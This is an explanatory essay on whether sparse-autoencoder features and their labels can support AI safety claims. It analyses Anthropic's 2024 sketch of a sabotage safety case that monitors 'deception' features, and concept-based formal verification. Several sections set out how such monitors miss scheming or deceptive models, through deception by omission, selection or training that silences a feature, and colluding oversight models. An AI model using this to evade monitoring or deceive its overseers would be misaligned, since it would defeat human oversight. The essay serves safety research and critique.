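# Safety claims about learned features and the errors they inherit from feature labels

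## Learned features, their labels and the safety claims made about them

Developers mostly judge an AI model's safety by giving it many prompts and counting the harmful answers. A model that misbehaves only in rare situations can pass such tests, so some researchers also want evidence from the model's internal computation. A typical claim based on such evidence is "the deception feature never fires". A *feature* here is one learned unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks the model's internal state into many small parts. "Deception" is the feature's *label*, a short description written by a person or a language model. The feature *fires* on a piece of text when its value there exceeds a stated threshold, usually zero.

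The claim literally means that one number never rose above a threshold on some set of inputs. A quick reader may take it to mean that the model does not deceive, but that conclusion requires further premises about the feature's label, which is not part of the SAE's computation.

Researchers hoped to base safety claims on features before they could extract features from large models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted to be confident that a model would never "deliberately deceive", and thought that listing every feature in the model would help because one could then make claims about all of them. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explained why a claim such as "a model will never lie" is hard to support: machine learning normally deals in averages over familiar data, while this claim concerns the worst case on unfamiliar data. Olah called the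 idea of enumerating features vague and highly speculative. A year later Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They hoped someone might one day be able to claim, among other things, that holding certain features down or up gives "high assurance" that the model will not help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

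The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* objects that checking every feature in turn only makes sense on a strong view of how far features account for what a model does. It describes the weaker versions of that view as probably true and the strong ones as probably false.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, the *activation*. The simplest way to interpret an activation is to work out what each number, or *neuron*, stands for, but this works for only some neurons. Most neurons in large language models respond to several unrelated things, so a reader learns little from a high value.

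The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks that had to compress five synthetic quantities into two numbers and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was mostly absent, the network could store more than two in overlapping directions, but this caused interference, where the presence of one quantity looks like a faint presence of others. Superposition gets easier as the number of dimensions grows because, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) explains, a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

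For large models this remains a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that neurons can mix meanings even when the network has neurons to spare, and that methods like the SAE can find readable features where there is no superposition. Readable features are therefore weak evidence that the model's own concepts come in that form.

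### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is a sum of overlapping directions, one can try to learn the directions and then ask which few are present on a given token. In the SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, an *encoder* first turns the activation x into one value per feature:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned set of weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The resulting list of values is the *sparse code*, sparse because nearly all of them are zero. A *decoder* then rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction dᵢ per feature, scaled by that feature's value, plus a constant b₀:

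x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small on average over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum after it penalizes each active feature in proportion to its value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The part of x that the SAE does not reconstruct, x − x̂, is the *residual*, and the full set of features is the *dictionary*.

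A small example shows what the price does. Take an activation of just two numbers, x = (3, 0.5), and a dictionary of three features with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). Let each feature's encoder weights equal its direction, let every offset be −1, let b₀ be zero and let λ be 2. Then:

- f₁ = ReLU(3 − 1) = 2
- f₂ = ReLU(0.5 − 1) = 0
- f₃ = ReLU(−2.2 − 1) = 0

The rebuilt activation is (2, 0), the residual is (1, 0.5), and the loss is 1.25 + 2 × 2 = 5.25. The values 3, 0.5 and 0 would rebuild x exactly, but their loss would be 2 × 3.5 = 7, so the training objective favours the worse reconstruction.

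Suppose the second feature is labeled "deception". The deception feature did not fire, but the activation has a component of 0.5 along that feature's direction. This component is entirely in the residual, and the language model still computes with x because the SAE only reads the activation and does not replace it. Whether such a small component affects the model's answer has to be tested, since it can't be inferred from the feature not firing. The first feature has a value of 2 where the activation has 3, an underestimate that researchers call shrinkage.

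Later SAE designs change the rule for when a feature fires. Barez and colleagues describe SAEs in which each feature learns its own threshold, and others that keep only the k largest values on each token, with k commonly between 32 and 150. In a top-k SAE, a feature can fail to fire just because k others had larger values, so whether a feature "never fires" depends partly on the SAE's design.

Real dictionaries are much larger than the example. Templeton and colleagues trained three on activations from the middle layer of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Most of the features did not correspond to single neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% had a correlation of 0.3 or less with even the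 best-matching neuron.

### How a feature gets its label

The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts and has no term for meaning. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), people must establish interpretability afterwards, typically by looking at the inputs on which a feature is most active and naming what they share. With millions of features, language models do most of this work.

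*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early version of the procedure. The researchers rescaled a feature's values to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and picked the 20 text fragments with the highest values. They showed GPT-4 five of these fragments with the value on each token, asked it when the feature fires, and used its answer as the label. To score the label, they gave it to GPT-3.5 and had it guess the feature's value on each token of ten other fragments, five highly activating and five random. A label scores well if the guesses match the true values. The researchers included highly activating fragments because a random sample of only 640 tokens would probably miss strong activations of all but the most common features.

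This procedure shows the labelling model little besides a feature's strongest activations, which can be unrepresentative. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, some neurons responded to one thing at their highest values and to a mixture at lower ones. Templeton and colleagues likewise found that features matched their labels less well as activation weakened. Newer pipelines sample more widely. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bins by how strongly the feature fires, including a bin where it is silent, and asks a Google model to describe the feature in at most 20 words. The same model then predicts from the description which bin a document came from. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one language model to write the descriptions and another to test them, partly on text where the feature is silent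 but a close neighbour in the dictionary fires. A label broad enough to fit both features fails on that text.

Label scores measure different things. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes *detection*, where the scoring model judges whole passages, from *fuzzing*, where it judges whether the right tokens within them are marked. A label that names the right word but misses the context in which the feature responds can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) identifies a limit of most such tests, which check a label against the kind of input it came from and not against the same content in another language or script.

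Some labels come from a feature's effects instead. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), the researchers counted an answer as non-deceptive if the model revealed a secret key and as deceptive otherwise. They then pushed individual transcoder features up or down and kept the 112 that flipped the outcome as "deception features". (A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a network block's output from its input.) The label does not distinguish between lying and following an instruction to keep the key secret, and a model that withholds the key may be doing either.

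### Probes, ablation and steering

Three other tools recur in this literature, and each supports a different sort of conclusion.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read a concept from activations. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* trained probes on yes/no answers to simple questions, then tested them on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that people can try out detection methods on them. Researchers choose a probe's concept before training it, whereas they name an SAE's features after the SAE has learned them. A probe's success shows only that the information can be read from the activations. In Olah's example of an image network, a probe can find a "dog head detector" in a layer that has so far worked out only snout, fur and eyes.

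*Ablation* means setting a feature's value to zero and seeing how behaviour changes. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), for instance, holds the feature at zero from the last input token onward while the model writes its answer. *Steering* means raising or lowering the value. When Templeton and colleagues set an "unsafe code" feature to five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote a program with a memory error that it otherwise avoided.

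Steering a feature can show that its direction influences a behaviour, but not that the feature fires when the behaviour arises by itself, so it does not prove that the feature's label is right. Bal demonstrates this in a small network whose true underlying quantities were known. Some pairs of quantities occupied exactly opposite directions, so a feature that pointed along one also lined up with the other, apart from the sign. When the other quantity was present, the encoder received a negative number, ReLU returned zero, and the feature did not fire. In five such pairs, Bal could steer a quantity precisely through a feature that never fired for it and so would have been useless for monitoring it. Ablating the feature had no effect.

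### Three statements inside one claim

"The deception feature never fires" can carry a conclusion about safety only if three separate things are true:

1. The feature stays silent on a given set of inputs.
2. The feature tracks the concept, so that whenever deception is present, the feature fires.
3. Where the concept is absent, the harm is absent too.

A large test can support the statement about silence, at least for inputs like those in the test, and a mathematical proof can sometimes establish it for every input in a defined range. Neither supports the other two statements. The proof would still hold if the label were changed from "deception" to "punctuation", because it depends only on weights, offsets and thresholds.

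Whether a feature tracks its concept depends on its *hit rate*, the share of cases containing the concept in which the feature fires. Labelling evidence mostly comes from checking whether the concept is present when the feature fires, which measures how rare *false alarms* are. A feature labelled "lying" that fired only on lies told in courtroom dramas would have no false alarms but would miss nearly all lies. Templeton and colleagues tested for false alarms at some length but had more trouble measuring hit rates. That requires an unbiased sample of texts containing the concept, and there is no obvious way to draw one for an abstract concept.

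It also matters which concept the feature is supposed to track. A model that can follow a detective story has to represent deception somehow, so a deception feature that never activated on any text would more likely be faulty than reassuring. Templeton and colleagues distinguish knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying, and a safety claim needs a feature that tracks actual lying. Elhage and colleagues had earlier written that they expected any capable model to represent bad behaviour, and suggested that the useful claim might be that such features play no part in particular computations.

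The step from concept to harm can fail even when the label is accurate. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it answered as though it had. Among the features active just before the answer, they found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they forced its value up, the model produced the word and explained that it could not forget. The original answer was untrue, but this feature's label did not mention deception, so someone watching only the features labelled for lying could have missed the false statement. Together, the tracking statement and the harm statement imply a *linking assumption*, that the unsafe behaviour cannot occur without the named feature firing. Anthropic's 2024 sketch of a *safety case* (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting) depends on such an assumption.

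Errors enter safety claims about features in three main ways. A label can be wrong, meaning that the feature responds to something other than the concept it is named for. A feature can split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, or fail to activate on cases where a more specific feature activates instead, so monitoring one feature covers only part of the concept. The dictionary can also be incomplete, in which case the model may represent and use the concept in a part of the activation that no feature captures.

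## Anthropic's 2024 sketch of a safety case based on feature monitoring

In November 2024, Anthropic researcher Roger Grosse published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* on the company's Alignment Science Blog. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could cause catastrophic harm, either through malicious users or by acting on their own. A developer can argue that a weaker model is safe by showing that it lacks the ability to do serious damage. Grosse asked how a developer might argue that a model with that ability is safe, and concentrated on sabotage, where the model deliberately undermines the tests and monitoring around it. One of the three sketches relies on features.

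Grosse wrote the sketch as a future developer might, describing in the past tense experiments that nobody had run, to find out what evidence such a case would need. Anthropic lists the sketches as hypothetical arguments, and Grosse concluded that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". A year later, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented a safety case for the models Anthropic had already deployed. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), that work exposed constraints that the hypothetical exercises had missed.

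### The argument and its evidence

The developer first trains an SAE or a similar tool on the model's activations and looks for features related to deception, malign planning and harmful intent. Grosse sorts these by how alarming it would be if they fired. *Features of high concern* should hardly ever fire in honest work. One example, discussed in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, is "intent to carry out a harmful plan". *Features of medium concern* are a problem only in some contexts. A lying feature may fire appropriately when a user asks the model to play a shady car salesman or join a game of Mafia, but it would be alarming if it fired while the model was vouching for a piece of code.

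The developer then monitors all internal and external use of the model. If high-concern features fire "more than a handful of times", the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. This rule requires an extremely precise feature. Suppose a model handles 100 million sessions of 1,000 tokens each. To expect no more than five false alarms, the developer needs a feature that fires wrongly on at most one token in 20 billion. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more real cases.

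The central claim, numbered C1.1, is that the model cannot sabotage the organization or undermine oversight without triggering this monitoring and a detailed analysis of the session. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations* described undermining oversight as subtly manipulating the systems that evaluate or monitor a model.

Grosse's sketch supports C1.1 with two experiments. In one, the developer builds model organisms that commit sabotage, ablates the features of concern and checks that the sabotage stops. In the other, a *red-blue game*, a red team tries to build a model organism that misbehaves in a particular context without the developer's tools detecting it.

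Other parts of the sketch protect this evidence. The developer steers features to make the model treat a situation as a test or as real use, then looks for changes in behaviour, since a model that behaved well only under test would invalidate every experiment. The developer also keeps the monitored features out of the training objective, because a model penalized for those features in training could learn to misbehave without activating them. Grosse considered it implausible that a model could work out how to control its own activations without such a training signal, but added that a real safety case would have to justify this. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* proposed testing this by asking Claude for a travel guide to San Francisco that activates its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, then checking whether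 larger models do better.

### The linking assumption

Let S(e) mean that the model commits sabotage in episode e, where an episode is one complete session. Let Fᵢ(e) mean that monitored feature i fires at least once during that episode. The linking assumption is then:

for every episode e of the deployed model, S(e) ⇒ F₁(e) or F₂(e) or … or Fₖ(e)

If this holds, no sabotage occurs in any episode where all k features stay inactive. The claim covers future episodes of the deployed model, which nobody has seen commit sabotage. All the evidence for the claim comes from other models and other episodes.

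C1.1 also depends on what developers do after the feature fires. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion listed two claims that the sketch leaves unstated: developers who analyse a flagged session will reliably recognize egregious behaviour in it, and they will stop unacceptable behaviour before it does harm. Recognizing sabotage may be hard with features of medium concern, because reviewers will have to spot it among flagged sessions that are probably mostly innocent.

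### What ablation can show

Ablation gives surprisingly good evidence for the linking assumption. Setting a feature's value to zero changes nothing if the value was already zero. So if ablating the feature stops the sabotage, the feature must have been firing in those episodes and contributing to the sabotage.

This reasoning works only if the developer sets the feature's value to zero. Some researchers instead remove the activation's entire component along the feature's direction, which can change behaviour even where the feature did not fire. In the small example with x = (3, 0.5), this would delete the 0.5 that the "deception" feature missed. As with steering, a change in behaviour would not show that the feature had fired.

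The sabotage might also stop because ablation made the model worse at everything, including the coding needed to write a subtle backdoor. To rule this out, the developer has to check that the ablated model still performs well on ordinary tasks, and that ablating other features of similar strength doesn't stop the sabotage.

Even a clean result applies only to the way this particular organism arrives at sabotage. Suppose a model could arrive at sabotage through either a feature for hiding things from overseers or a feature for loyalty to an outside party. If the developer's training happened to produce an organism that always uses the concealment feature, ablating that feature will stop the sabotage every time, and the feature will look necessary. But a deployed model that acts out of loyalty might never activate it.

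A commenter in the LessWrong discussion made this objection to C1.1 in general terms, arguing that an unknown combination of features might produce sabotage, that the developers might have missed relevant features, or that the cause might be a mechanism that features describe badly. The commenter accepted that ablation gives some evidence about which features contribute, but could not see how it would identify a necessary condition with near certainty. They also expected this evidence to weaken as systems become more intelligent and can commit sabotage in more ways. More ablation on the same model organisms does not resolve the objection, because each experiment starts from a route to sabotage that the developer already knows.

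The number of organisms also matters, and the sketch imagines only three. Another commenter there estimated that, even if the monitoring works on all three, there is naively still about a one-third chance that it fails completely in deployment. If the three were random draws from all the ways a model could go wrong, and the monitoring caught all three, the developer could be 95% confident only that it would catch at least 37% of those ways, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. In March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a larger set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. If those were random draws, catching all 56 would raise the figure to about 95%. But researchers build the kinds of misbehaviour they can think of, so no existing collection is a random draw.

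Red-blue games partly answer the objection about unknown routes, because the red team's job is to find them. The most informative version would tell the red team which features the developer watches and let it train its model organism to keep them inactive. If a capable red team repeatedly failed under those rules, the developer would learn much more than it would from ablation. UK AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, also wanted a red team or other evidence to show that interpretability is accurate when a safety case uses it to detect misalignment. It warned against expecting high-confidence sketches in 2024. Audits of models deliberately built to sabotage can also partly fail. When Anthropic tested its pre-release auditing on three such models, the automated auditor found only one on its own, and a person had to read transcripts to catch the other two.

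### Turning silence into a number

The linking assumption is probably too strong to be exactly true, but a weaker version still gives a result that seems useful. Suppose the model deceives in a share p of episodes, and a single feature labelled "deception" has a hit rate of h, meaning that it fires in a share h of those episodes. If q is the share of all episodes in which the feature fires, then q ≥ h·p, and q is greater than h·p if the feature also has false alarms.

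Suppose the feature stays silent in n independent episodes. The probability of this is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. It falls below 5% once qn exceeds ln 20, or about 3. With 95% confidence, then, q is at most about 3/n, and dividing by the hit rate gives a bound on deception:

p ≤ 3 / (n·h)

For a million silent episodes and a hit rate of 0.6, the bound is 3/600,000, or 5 deceptive episodes in a million.

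False alarms do not invalidate this bound, because they only make it less likely that the feature never fires. But if the feature fires in five episodes and nobody examines them, the 3 in the formula becomes about 10.5, and the bound rises to 17.5 in a million. If reviewers examine all five and correctly find no deception, the bound stays at 5 in a million.

Independence is harder to satisfy, since many sessions may be near copies, such as a hundred instances of one agent working on the same task. If a million episodes come in 10,000 batches of 100, and the episodes within each batch behave alike, then n is effectively 10,000 and the bound is 500 in a million.

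### How the bound fails

The hit rate h is an average over the deceptive episodes in some test set, not a fixed property of the feature as assumed so far. Suppose four fifths of those episodes were lies and one fifth were deception by omission, where the model's answer contains nothing false but leaves out what the user needed to know. If the feature fires on 75% of the lies and none of the omissions, the overall hit rate is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6, the same as before.

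A million silent episodes now limit lies to 3/750,000, or 4 in a million. They put no limit at all on omissions. The model could mislead by omission in every one of the million episodes and the feature would stay just as silent. The bound of 5 in a million holds only if the deployed model lies and omits in the same proportions as the test set, which depended on whichever examples the researchers collected. Other proportions give very different bounds:

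| Share of the deployed model's deception that is omission | Actual hit rate | Bound after a million silent episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 5 in a million |
| 60% | 0.3 | 10 in a million |
| 90% | 0.075 | 40 in a million |
| 99% | 0.0075 | 400 in a million |
| 100% | 0 | none |

The developer cannot tell from the monitoring which row applies, because the feature is silent in all of them.

Neither more episodes nor a proof helps with omissions. If someone proved mathematically that the feature never fires on any input, q would be exactly zero. For lies, q ≥ 0.75·p would then force p to be zero. For omissions, the inequality would become 0 ≥ 0·p, which is true for any p. Even the conclusion about lies depends on the 0.75, which came from test data.

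### Selecting for a silent feature

The mix of lies and omissions in a released model is also likely to be worse than in the test set, because developers choose which models to release.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 900 are honest, 80 lie and 20 mislead by omission. Each of the 100 deceptive models deceives in one episode in 10,000. The developer runs each candidate through 100,000 episodes and rejects it if the feature fires even once. On average, a lying model will lie ten times in that test and set off the feature 7.5 times, so its chance of passing is roughly one in 1,800. All 80 lying models will almost certainly fail, while the 900 honest models and the 20 that mislead by omission will pass.

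The test has reduced the share of deceptive models among the candidates from 10% to about 2.2%. But the average hit rate on the remaining deception is below 0.002, so a developer who puts 0.6 into the formula for a model that has passed will get a meaningless bound. Running the same test for ten times as long would not remove any of the 20.

Training a model until the feature stops activating can be worse than rejecting the model, because it can create new cases of deception that the feature misses. Suppose the developer retrains the 80 lying models instead of discarding them, and in each round half of the models that still lie become honest, a tenth switch from lying to omission, and the rest keep lying and need another round. When the process ends, five sixths of the 80 are honest and one sixth, about 13 models, mislead by omission. All 1,000 candidates now pass, and about 33 of them are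 deceptive. These proportions are only illustrative, and how often real training would make deception undetectable by a feature instead of removing it is an empirical question.

The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar point in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* while discussing Anthropic's Claude 4. If a developer's procedure ends by releasing a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that passes the tests, the released model is certain to pass, so it is no longer clear that passing is evidence of alignment.

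Grosse's precaution against training on the monitored features removes the most direct form of this problem, but some selection remains. Withdrawing a model after a handful of firings is a mild form of selection, since the developer falls back on an existing weaker model. The selection pressure grows if the developer then changes the training data, trains a new model and monitors again, repeating this until a model passes. By doing this, the developer searches for models in which the feature rarely fires, even without including it in the training objective.

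### Finding features that hardly ever fire

The argument so far assumes that the developer has the right features. Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find the high-concern ones. An SAE generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and high-concern features by definition rarely occur in ordinary use. If the intent to carry out a harmful plan occurs on one token in ten billion and the developer trains the SAE on a billion tokens, there is about a 90% chance that the training data contains no example of it. Automatic labelling has the same problem, since it needs examples of the feature firing.

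The developer therefore needs activations from somewhere other than normal use, and Goldowsky-Dill went through the possible sources:

- The developer could learn the features on the base model, before safety training, and hope that they carry over to the finished one.
- The developer could run the model over transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not produce itself. In that case the model is reading about a harmful act, which may not look the same internally as committing one.
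- The developer could prompt the model to behave badly. This probably can't be enough for high-concern features, because a developer does not want a model that would commit a catastrophe even on instruction.
- The developer could steer the model into behaving badly, though it is not clear how to learn features on a steered model and then apply them to the unsteered one.

Features of medium concern are easier to study. For example, the developer can learn a deception feature from lies told in games of Mafia and other low-stakes settings, then test whether it also activates when the model describes backdoored code as safe.

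All of these options depend on features transferring to a setting where nobody has observed them. Goldowsky-Dill thought a developer could gather enough evidence to believe transfer likely, but would struggle to be highly confident. Testing transfer requires realistic model organisms. Models with poisoned training data seem feasible to build, but realistic *schemers*, models that secretly pursue their own aims while appearing cooperative, seem difficult. A developer could also wait for the first real model that schemes against its developers and study that, which Goldowsky-Dill called "a risky game to be playing".

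Goldowsky-Dill also suggested working through specific cases, such as a schemer that inserts a backdoor into the code of the server it runs on, or an oversight model that colludes with the model it is supposed to monitor. In the collusion case, the harmful act is failing to flag something, which resembles deception by omission, and a feature learned from active plotting might well not fire.

Grosse replied that finding high-concern features was an open problem and might be impossible. Single features might never indicate malign behaviour well enough, in which case the safety case could use circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation together) or a rule that combines features. Grosse gave the example of a rule that is met when a feature for harmful intent is active and features for attributing the thoughts to a fictional character are not.

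Rules of this form make the monitoring more precise but reduce its coverage. The condition about fictional characters would remove many false alarms from novels and role-play. But it can only lower the hit rate, because every real case it excludes is one the harmful-intent feature alone would have caught. For example, the rule would miss a model that planned real sabotage as if it were playing a villain.

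Combining features with "or" has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, adding a second feature that fires on 75% of omissions would bring the bound to 4 in a million for any mixture of lies and omissions. But the two features' false alarms would add up, and the developer would have to know that omissions were a problem before looking for a feature to catch them.

### How much a necessary feature would be worth

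In the most favourable estimate in the LessWrong discussion, a commenter would be more than about 80% confident that a feature would catch any particular sabotage attempt by an ASL-4 schemer. This assumed that the feature had proved necessary in every case of misbehaviour across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and that the researchers had found it with very little optimization on those cases. The commenter estimated that this, together with convincing evidence against the model and a shutdown, would cut the risk from deployment by more than a factor of five.

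The second condition guards against coincidence. If a dictionary had 34 million features, each firing at random in half of all episodes, about 32 of them would fire in all ten sabotage episodes of a small test and in none of its ten honest ones. Real features are much more selective, but a search through millions of them can still turn up one that fits the known cases but no others.

The commenter still thought it unlikely that anyone would find a feature meeting both conditions, and that such a feature might have too many false alarms. The model organisms might also coordinate to route all their misbehaviour through one feature, so that the developers would trust the wrong monitor. The commenter thought this would be hard for models at that level, but wanted an evaluation to check.

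The strength of the monitoring depends on what the 80% means. If the feature misses each attempt independently with probability 0.2, a scheming model that tries three times has less than a 1% chance of going unnoticed, and that chance shrinks with every further attempt. If the 80% is instead the confidence that the feature works on this model at all, there is still a 20% chance of seeing nothing after a thousand attempts. The objection about unknown routes to sabotage supports the second reading. Under that reading, the result is the same as in the example of the 1,000 candidates, where the test removed 80 of the 100 deceptive models and further testing with the same feature would have removed no more.

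On that reading, the monitoring falls well short of what some people want from a safety case. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* suggests that such a case might have to show that the total existential risk from a company over its lifetime is below 0.25%. If the monitoring fails one time in five, the developer would need other grounds to believe that the chance of a catastrophe without monitoring is below 1.25% to meet that limit.

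## Formal verification of specifications written in learned concepts

A formal proof can cover every input in a stated range, whereas monitoring gives evidence only about inputs a model has already received. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) attempted such proofs for an image classifier. They used a solver to check properties such as "if the classifier says truck, wheels are more strongly present than ears", and took such a property to mean that the classifier predicts trucks for the right reasons. Their concepts come from a second model instead of an SAE, but their proofs, like claims about labelled features, depend on numbers being matched correctly to words.

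### The specification language

Mangal and colleagues call their language Con_spec. It has two basic statements:

- >(x, con₁, con₂), a *strength predicate*, means that concept con₁ is more strongly present in image x than concept con₂. The short form is con₁ > con₂.
- predict(x, c) means that the classifier assigns image x to class c.

Longer specifications combine these with "not", "and" and "or". Since "if A then B" amounts to "not A, or B", the truck property becomes:

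predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

This has the same form as the linking assumption in Grosse's sketch, that sabotage implies a monitored feature fires. But a solver can handle the condition that the classifier outputs "truck" because it is a formula over ten output scores, and nobody has a formula for sabotage.

Con_spec also defines hasCon(x, con), which means con is more strongly present in x than every other concept on the list. Taken literally, this means no image could have both wheels and metal, because each would have to be more strongly present than the other. A specification starting "if the image has wheels and metal" would then be true of every classifier, since no image could meet its condition, and a solver would prove it as readily as a meaningful specification. Mangal and colleagues avoid this by comparing a concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to the image.

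### Turning words into numbers

The language leaves the meaning of "more strongly present" to a separate function, called the *concept map* or rep. This function takes a concept and an image and returns a number, and wheels > ears is true of an image if the number for wheels is larger. Con_spec accepts any function of this type, even if it is inaccurate.

Mangal and colleagues built rep from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. For each concept, they inserted its name into several dozen caption templates, ran the captions through CLIP and averaged the resulting vectors. Some templates suit nouns better than adjectives. For example, "a doodle of a {}" becomes "a doodle of a wet" when the concept is "wet".

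The classifier they tested was ResNet18, a standard image network with its own internal vectors. Just before its last layer, it has turned each image x into 512 numbers, the *embedding* e(x). To compare these with CLIP's vectors, they fitted a matrix M and an offset d so that M·e(x) + d comes as close as possible to CLIP's own vector for the same image. The concept score is then:

rep(con)(x) = cos(M·e(x) + d, v_con)

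Here v_con is the averaged caption vector. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. On test images, the fitted map had an R² of 0.786, so it left about a fifth of the variation in CLIP's vectors unexplained.

### Why the proof needs only the last layer

A solver cannot easily reason about the whole of ResNet18, let alone CLIP as well. Theorem 1 of the paper removes the need:

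(f, rep, B) ⊨ s ⇔ (f_head, rep′, e(B)) ⊨ s

The left side means that specification s holds for the whole classifier f on every image in a set B. The right side means that s holds for the last layer alone, f_head, on every embedding that the images in B produce. Here, rep′ computes concept scores directly from the embedding.

The theorem is true because an image affects both the predicted class and the concept scores only through its embedding. Each basic statement therefore has the same truth value for an image as for its embedding, and so does any combination of statements using "not", "and" and "or". It also follows that no specification can distinguish two images with the same embedding. The solver only has to handle one linear layer that takes 512 numbers and returns 10.

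### What the solver found

The images came from RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with each image labeled by people for 18 attributes. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gave 72 strength predicates for trucks (6 × 12) and 522 across all ten classes. ResNet18 classified 96.73% of the test images correctly.

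To prove the truck property, the solver, SCIP, searches for a counterexample: an embedding w that the classifier calls a truck although ears score at least as high as wheels. With every caption vector scaled to length 1, SCIP makes ε as large as possible subject to:

- lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each of the 512 coordinates
- score of truck ≥ score of every other class
- z = M·w + d
- z·v_ears ≥ z·v_wheels + ε

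If ε cannot reach zero, no counterexample exists and the property holds. Cosines would normally make the problem nonlinear, but the length of z cancels because it appears on both sides of the last line. Each check took at most a few seconds.

The first line restricts the search to a region. Without it, Mangal and colleagues found that proofs usually fail on inputs that are not meaningful images. Nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic images mathematically, so they used three kinds of box:

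- A1 takes all images that the classifier calls trucks and records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate.
- A2 does the same for correctly classified trucks only.
- A3 sorts the images by which neurons are active and draws a box around each group, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

A property can fail in such a box even if every image satisfies it. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, w₁ and w₂, and the classifier labels an image a truck when w₁ ≥ w₂. The wheels score is w₁, the ears score is w₂ + 0.5, and the property is that wheels score higher than ears on every truck. Two truck photographs with embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 0) satisfy it, with wheels ahead by 3 to 1.5 and by 1 to 0.5. The smallest box around them also contains (1, 1), which neither photograph produced. The classifier would still label that point a truck, but ears score higher there, by 1.5 to 1.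 A proof over a box covers every image whose embedding lies inside it, but a counterexample may not correspond to any image.

Most of the results were counterexamples. Among the truck properties, rectangular > patterned had the smallest violation in both A1 and A2, and wheels > colored-eyes had one of the larger ones. Every violation was smaller in A2 than in A1, which Mangal and colleagues expected because A2 covers cases the classifier gets right. But the A2 box lies inside the A1 box, so the largest violation in A2 could not exceed the largest in A1 for any classifier.

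The A3 boxes had even smaller violations, and different boxes satisfied different properties. Every property held in two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes. Each of those three boxes contained only one input, so the proof amounted to computing the scores for one image.

The same check on CLIP, used as a classifier, found counterexamples in every case. The boxes extended 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations either side of the average image of the class. The violation was about 0.3 in the smallest box and about 6 in the largest, so these are not differences between cosines, which cannot exceed 2. The boxes may also contain few real photographs, in which case even a successful proof would have covered very little. If the 512 coordinates were independent and normally distributed, only about one image in 23 billion would fall inside the widest box. Real coordinates are correlated, so the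 true share is higher, but it might still be very small.

Mangal and colleagues concluded that the properties "hold only in small regions" and thought that many of the violations came from noise in the regions. Their reading is reasonable, but it means that the proofs cover little and a developer can't tell which counterexamples matter.

### The condition on every proof

Even a proof over a large region would have been conditional, because the verification is, as Mangal and colleagues write, "sound only with respect to the interpretation" that rep gives to the predicates. The proof would be the same if the vector for "wheels" actually tracked roads.

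More recent exact guarantees depend on the same condition. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far an image's vector can move towards a description before the predicted class changes. One photograph of gyoza is classified as "gyoza" until its vector has moved 0.77 of the way towards "triangular", and then as "samosa". The calculation is exact for the vector of the prompt "a photo of triangular gyoza", but it does not show whether that vector represents a triangular shape.

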